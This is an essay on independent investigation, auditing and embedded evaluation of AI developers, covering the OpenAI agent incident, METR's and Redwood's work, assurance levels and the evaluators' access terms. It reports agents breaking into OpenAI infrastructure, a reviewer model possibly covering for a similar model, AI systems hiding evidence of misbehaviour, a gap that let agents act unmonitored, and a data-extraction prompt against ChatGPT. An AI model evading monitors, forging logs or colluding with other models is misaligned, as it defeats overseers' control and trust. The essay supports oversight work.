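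Using a different company's model as the reviewer, as the October practices now recommend, would have reduced the risk that the reviewer favoured, or even covered for, a model like itself. But people would still have had to trust summaries they had no time to verify, which was the basic problem.

OpenAI also did not let the investigators assess how well its safeguards worked, how far the agents had penetrated its systems, or whether its planned repairs would be adequate. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, told the newspaper that the break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure was probably more important for judging how severe the incident was than the part his colleague had studied.

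The investigation's independence is disputed. A commenter under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, a copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, argued that no other industry would call it independent, because OpenAI could remove text and decide whether to invite the same people again. METR acknowledges that its staff were aware a harsh report might discourage companies from calling in outsiders, and that this affected some drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI limited the public report to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private report had more than 100.

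The terms did let METR say whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an agreed explanation, and METR states that OpenAI had not. The findings on motive and organisation are based on a large body of records and are probably sound. The public still has to rely on OpenAI to know how bad the whole episode was.

METR has proposed that developers log all such incidents and investigate the root causes of the most serious, with independent researchers conducting or at least reviewing the investigations. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, argues that trade secrets are no obstacle to investigations, because investigators get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have intellectual property.

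### Testing public products

Outsiders can look for problems before a disaster happens, because anyone with an account can test a public product with its real filters in place. In 2023, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities found that a simple repetitive prompt made ChatGPT output passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI at the end of August and waited 90 days before publishing.

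The way security researchers have long reported software faults suits AI less well. A developer can often repair a program with a few lines of code, whereas retraining a model may make a fault rarer without removing it. A prompt that triggers a fault in one company's model may also work on other companies' models, and the person who finds it has no obvious place to send a warning to all the companies.

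Developers' terms of service commonly forbid users to bypass safeguards, collect answers automatically or reverse-engineer the product. A thorough test may involve all three. The company can close the tester's account, as Midjourney did to the artist Reid Southen after he showed that its image generator could reproduce scenes from well-known films. It could also sue. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but this policy doesn't bind companies, and a test for racial bias or bad medical advice may not count as security research.

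In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow disclosure rules, and not to close their accounts. Without the second promise, testers would be safe from lawsuits but could still be locked out of the product. Developers reasonably fear that criminals would pose as researchers, and one answer is for a university or another trusted body to vouch for testers. In 2025, Longpre and others also proposed shared disclosure, with a standard form for reporting flaws and a central body that would pass each report to every developer affected.

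Public databases of AI incidents take reports from anyone, but they rarely contain an agent's reasoning or other sensitive records that would help establish a cause. Much of their content comes from the press, so newsworthy events are overrepresented. Gray Swan, which launched a public tracker in December 2026, sells security testing and protection for AI systems. Its staff know a great deal about how models fail, but a long list of failures also helps sell its products. One of its founders, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, which is another reason to check the tracker's entries against the original reports.

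### Incidents that go unreported

The number of incidents that developers report depends on how hard they look:

R = N × d × r

The number of reported incidents can rise even when fewer incidents occur, because it also depends on the share that developers detect and the share of those that they report. Suppose there are 1,000 incidents in a year, and developers detect 10% and report half of those. The public hears of 50. If the number of incidents falls to 800 the next year but better monitoring raises detection to 30%, and developers still report half of what they detect, the public hears of 120.

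Detection is often slow, even for incidents that eventually become public. According to TechRadar's article, a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went unnoticed for 72 days, Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model, and Australia learned of the Medicare breach after 84 days. These incidents were all found, so they can't show how many others were not. The article's author counted over 80 incidents, compared with about 30 that the companies disclosed.

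A company that searches its records thoroughly will look worse than one that doesn't, at least for a while. Regulators can reduce the incentive not to search by penalising failure to look or to report more heavily than the incident itself. American aviation goes further for near-misses by letting pilots report their own mistakes to NASA in confidence, and the regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that they report promptly. A similar scheme might encourage companies to report AI near-misses, but leniency would be hard to defend for a company that had ignored repeated warnings.

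Investigators can also lose evidence by waiting. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants in a NIST workshop in May pointed out that an AI system may behave differently under similar conditions, so investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST now plans to examine how its advice on keeping logs should change for AI.

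Publication can also help attackers, who can copy a working jailbreak within minutes. Researchers can hold back the technical details until a flaw is repaired, but some flaws can't be repaired, such as one in a model whose weights are already public. In those cases, researchers can only warn people who run the model and describe the danger in general terms.

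## Auditors and evaluators working inside developers

Researchers from METR and Redwood arrived at OpenAI only after the Hugging Face attack was over. Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised some outsiders ongoing access. Such access lets outsiders follow a model through training, read internal records, question staff and examine systems that the company never releases.

An ordinary outside test covers much less. OpenAI gave outside groups early versions of GPT-5 to test for abilities such as hacking and deception. The groups could report how the model did, but they could not learn from these tests whether staff were using a stronger model internally or whether a manager had overruled the safety team.

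*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about the part of a company it examined but wrong about the whole. An audit of ChatGPT alone, for example, would have missed the Medicare breach. A company's public product may be well controlled while an internal tool has far broader permissions. The company may also change its filters a week after the audit, or guard its public interface carefully but leave the weights exposed.

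### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit of a company can support. Charnock and colleagues' AL1 to AL3 instead describe access for testing a model.

| Level | Time and rough cost | Evidence | Example of a conclusion | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Prompts to several versions, with filters on and off; written reasoning; some internal documents; the company's own statements | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
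| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access; samples of logs and training data; records of computing use and past incidents; interviews across departments | The company's tests gave the same results when repeated, and it followed its release rules | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; continuous monitoring; relevant internal messages; authority to examine anything | The company ran no undisclosed training above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself; compromised hardware |
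| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; unannounced inspections; several independent teams | The company kept to agreed limits, even if it tried to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating |

A high level doesn't mean that a company is safe. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that its safeguards are very poor.

The biggest practical change comes between AAL-1 and AAL-2. At AAL-1 auditors mostly take the company's word for things they can't test, while at AAL-2 they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They also check that the model they examined is the one in public use, for example with the statistical comparisons described earlier. But they still assume the company isn't actively deceiving them.

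Most evaluators were below even AAL-1 in December 2025. They typically had only black-box access, under confidential, case-by-case contracts, and rarely looked at how a company makes decisions. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for leading developers in general and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced ones. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026 and AAL-3 possibly by early 2027, if large investments began soon. The AAL-3 date looks optimistic, since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced an arrangement that lets outsiders examine any system or decision they choose.

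The paper's cost figures are loose estimates. Its many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would get some of the work if companies followed the paper's advice.

### Checking one claim

Suppose a developer claims that "this model is monitored whenever it uses tools". An auditor would first have to make the claim precise. "This model" could mean only the public version, or it could include the unreleased and fine-tuned copies that staff use. "Monitored" could mean that a computer stores a record, that a second model reads the record, or that a person responds to an alert.

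*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists evidence an auditor needs: policies and organisation charts, internal reports and system designs, interviews and incident records, and technical material such as logs and code.

The auditor asks for the monitoring policy, a list of every place where the model can run a tool, and the names of the people who can grant exceptions. Comparing that list with the company's records of computing use may reveal an unlisted server that one team set up for itself.

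Auditors interview engineers from different teams about how they start an agent when the monitoring software is down. If the policy forbids doing so but two engineers describe the same shortcut, the auditor has found an undocumented exception.

An auditor cannot check a monitor's coverage by sampling the monitor's own log, because that log contains only actions that were monitored. The auditor needs to compare it with a second record, such as the one that the tool servers keep. Suppose the servers recorded 10 million tool calls in a day, and the auditor picks 3,000 of them at random and finds them all in the monitor's log. The auditor can then say with 95% confidence that the monitor missed fewer than about 0.1% of the calls. That could still be about 10,000 calls, all from one badly configured project. Sampling each project separately would give a better chance of finding such a project.

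In trials, the auditor has agents take harmless actions that resemble forbidden ones, including by unusual routes such as a scheduled job or a program that starts another program. The auditor also switches the monitor off in a test environment to see whether the agents stop or carry on unobserved.

Coverage is only part of the result. The share of bad actions that the company does something about is roughly

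c × d × a

where c is the share of actions that reach the monitor, d is the share of bad ones among those that it flags, and a is the share of those alerts that staff act on. If c is 99.9%, d is 80% and a is 50%, the company deals with about 40% of bad actions, although its claim to monitor the model is very nearly true.

At AAL-1, the auditor might have little more than the documents and a signed statement. At AAL-2, it would match samples of logs and run trials, and at AAL-3 it would repeat the matching automatically, since a new tool could make the claim false the next day. An AAL-4 auditor would also consider whether someone, possibly the model itself, had forged the logs. In October 2026, METR argued that developers should treat the software that records agents' actions as critical to security, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

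### METR's work inside developers

METR has checked the arguments in developers' risk reports and has also tried to defeat their monitoring.

| Work | What the evaluators could use | What became of the results |
|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report, October 2025 | The unredacted report, an unredacted draft of an internal review, written answers, and interviews with key employees | A public review that tries to mark where its conclusions rest on non-public evidence |
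| Test of Anthropic's agent monitoring, March 2026 | Three weeks for one researcher, with substantial access to internal systems and staff on hand to answer questions | A short public post, with more detail in May; Anthropic received a 26-page report, and some METR staff a redacted version |
| Test of OpenAI's agent monitoring, July and August 2026 | Three weeks for one METR and one Redwood researcher, with internal code, documents and some technical staff | A broad public summary; OpenAI received a 61-page report |

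In the 2025 review, METR assessed a case that Anthropic had built about itself. METR drew on interviews and an internal critique as well as a published report, but Anthropic still chose most of the evidence. METR also wrote two versions of a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The second version covered changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report (METR, 2026). According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, its evidence included material from an earlier review. That material included answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages missing from the public version of the report covered by the earlier review.

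METR (2026) reported that its researcher found several new weaknesses while testing monitoring at Anthropic, some of which the company had since fixed, but none that severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report. METR disclosed that only some of its staff received even the redacted report, so most of METR could not check that judgment against the evidence.

At OpenAI, the evaluators found a weakness that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions unmonitored, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. A claim like the one in the worked example would therefore have been wrong in some circumstances, and OpenAI's documents alone might never have shown it. OpenAI said it had repaired every weakness that affected the safeguards in use, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

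OpenAI could redact the public summary of that test, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where it notes otherwise, no company had removed further information that was important to its conclusions. Readers can't see the missing passages in either document, but only the pilot study gives them this assurance from someone who has.

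### The promises of September 2026

On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same, with "employee-like access". Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published six days later, said such evaluators would observe models during training, follow decisions about those models, speak directly to employees and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. It also acknowledged that nobody had set standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report.

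OpenAI published its own principles on 22 September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the principles include time for a company to fix problems before publication. They also let assessors control their findings and let the company protect sensitive information. It is hard to keep both promises when the sensitive information is the evidence for a finding.

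That conflict soon arose in the negotiations. As late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* in The Indian Express. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. The companies' worry about leaks is reasonable, since an evaluator who works at two rival companies could unintentionally carry ideas between them.

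### The White House Accord and two California bills

In the White House Accord of 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Formosa Deportiva's repost of a CNBC article, attributes this wording to the accord. The phrase could cover six people with company laptops or a consultant who reads a few policies. The accord is voluntary, so a company that chose the consultant would risk little more than embarrassment.

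SB 813, as introduced in California in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models a defence in some lawsuits. AB 1405, introduced in the state the same year, would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report their misconduct.

SB 813 would have given developers a stronger reason than the accord does to accept outside scrutiny, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. A register like AB 1405's would help people identify bad auditors, but it would not give good auditors access to developers.

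### Who got in, and what they can see

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Evaluator | Where | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, six people | Anthropic | The company's risks, incidents and practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
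| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Anthropic has to approve publication |
| Apollo Research, six people | OpenAI, for four months | Whether models could covertly work against the company, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI chooses which staff it can speak to and can withhold some information |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward | One run only; a broader test of monitoring awaits agreement |
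| Transluce | OpenAI, for six weeks | The quality of the company's own tests of model behaviour | Cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Models' internals during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

METR has the widest access at Anthropic. Its staff have offices, company hardware and access to roughly the same systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can criticise publicly without revealing the redacted material. The company also encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

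Keeping customer data off limits protects users, but it leaves an important gap because METR could not read what customers ask Claude or what customers' agents do. METR could learn how Anthropic monitors its own agents and how its staff respond to alerts, but it would have to rely on the company's summaries of customer use, as the outside researchers who studied Claude conversations did.

The terms at OpenAI are narrower and vary by assessor. The assessors can use some unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring records. But they cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and Apollo must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who is not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that interviews help evaluators find their blind spots (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program;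 researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, which lets readers discount the result. But a problem that an employee describes may still be left out of the report if it left no written trace.

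The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but pointed out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader study of misbehaviour than the one it got. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI can in many cases approve individual members of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the objection is fair, because OpenAI could use this power to keep out the investigators it fears most.

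OpenAI dismissed three safety employees in October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Outsiders can't determine who is right, but either way the dismissals may discourage other employees from speaking candidly in interviews, since they may not know exactly what they are allowed to discuss.

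### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and the two firms already had a joint business group. Each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Accenture could therefore lose more than the evaluation contract if it wrote a harsh report. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they examine. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate.

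Non-profits depend on developers in a different way. METR says in *Featured Research* that it takes no payment for this work, although developers give it access and free use of their models. It raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, so it can probably afford to lose any one company's help with costs. But donations cannot replace access to unreleased models, so METR still faces the pressure not to offend developers that it acknowledged after the Hugging Face investigation.

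Anthropic compared its arrangement to banking, where regulators station permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Those inspectors answer to a public authority, and the bank can't choose or remove them. METR's six researchers do similar work without these protections.

A shortage of qualified people may be a bigger obstacle than money. At $1 million each, METR's $71 million would cover about 70 AAL-2 audits. But the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments. Placing six people at each of the accord's six signatories would require 36 specialists. The companies have discussed a rule against working at two companies at once, which would prevent one team from covering several of them.

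Evaluators also have to protect what they learn. METR disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. A small non-profit that holds several companies' secrets could become an easier target than any of the companies.

Some remedies need no new law. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard contracts stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and that people wait before moving between auditing and the industry. Governments could also require audits of the AI they buy. At AAL-3, someone other than the company would have to pay the auditor. For instance, companies could pay into a common fund that a public body would use to hire and assign auditors.

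Gomez and colleagues suggest that developers also set up internal audit teams that report to the board. Such a team could see secrets that a company won't show outsiders, and could keep checking after outside auditors leave. It would still work for the company, so its findings would be more useful to directors than to a sceptical public.

Brundage and colleagues also want a non-profit to oversee the auditors, modelled on the board that does this for auditors of American public companies. The government would approve the non-profit's standards, and the non-profit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. At AAL-3, an oversight body would receive the unredacted reports and could judge whether a redaction protects a trade secret or only spares the company embarrassment, which readers of the public version cannot do.
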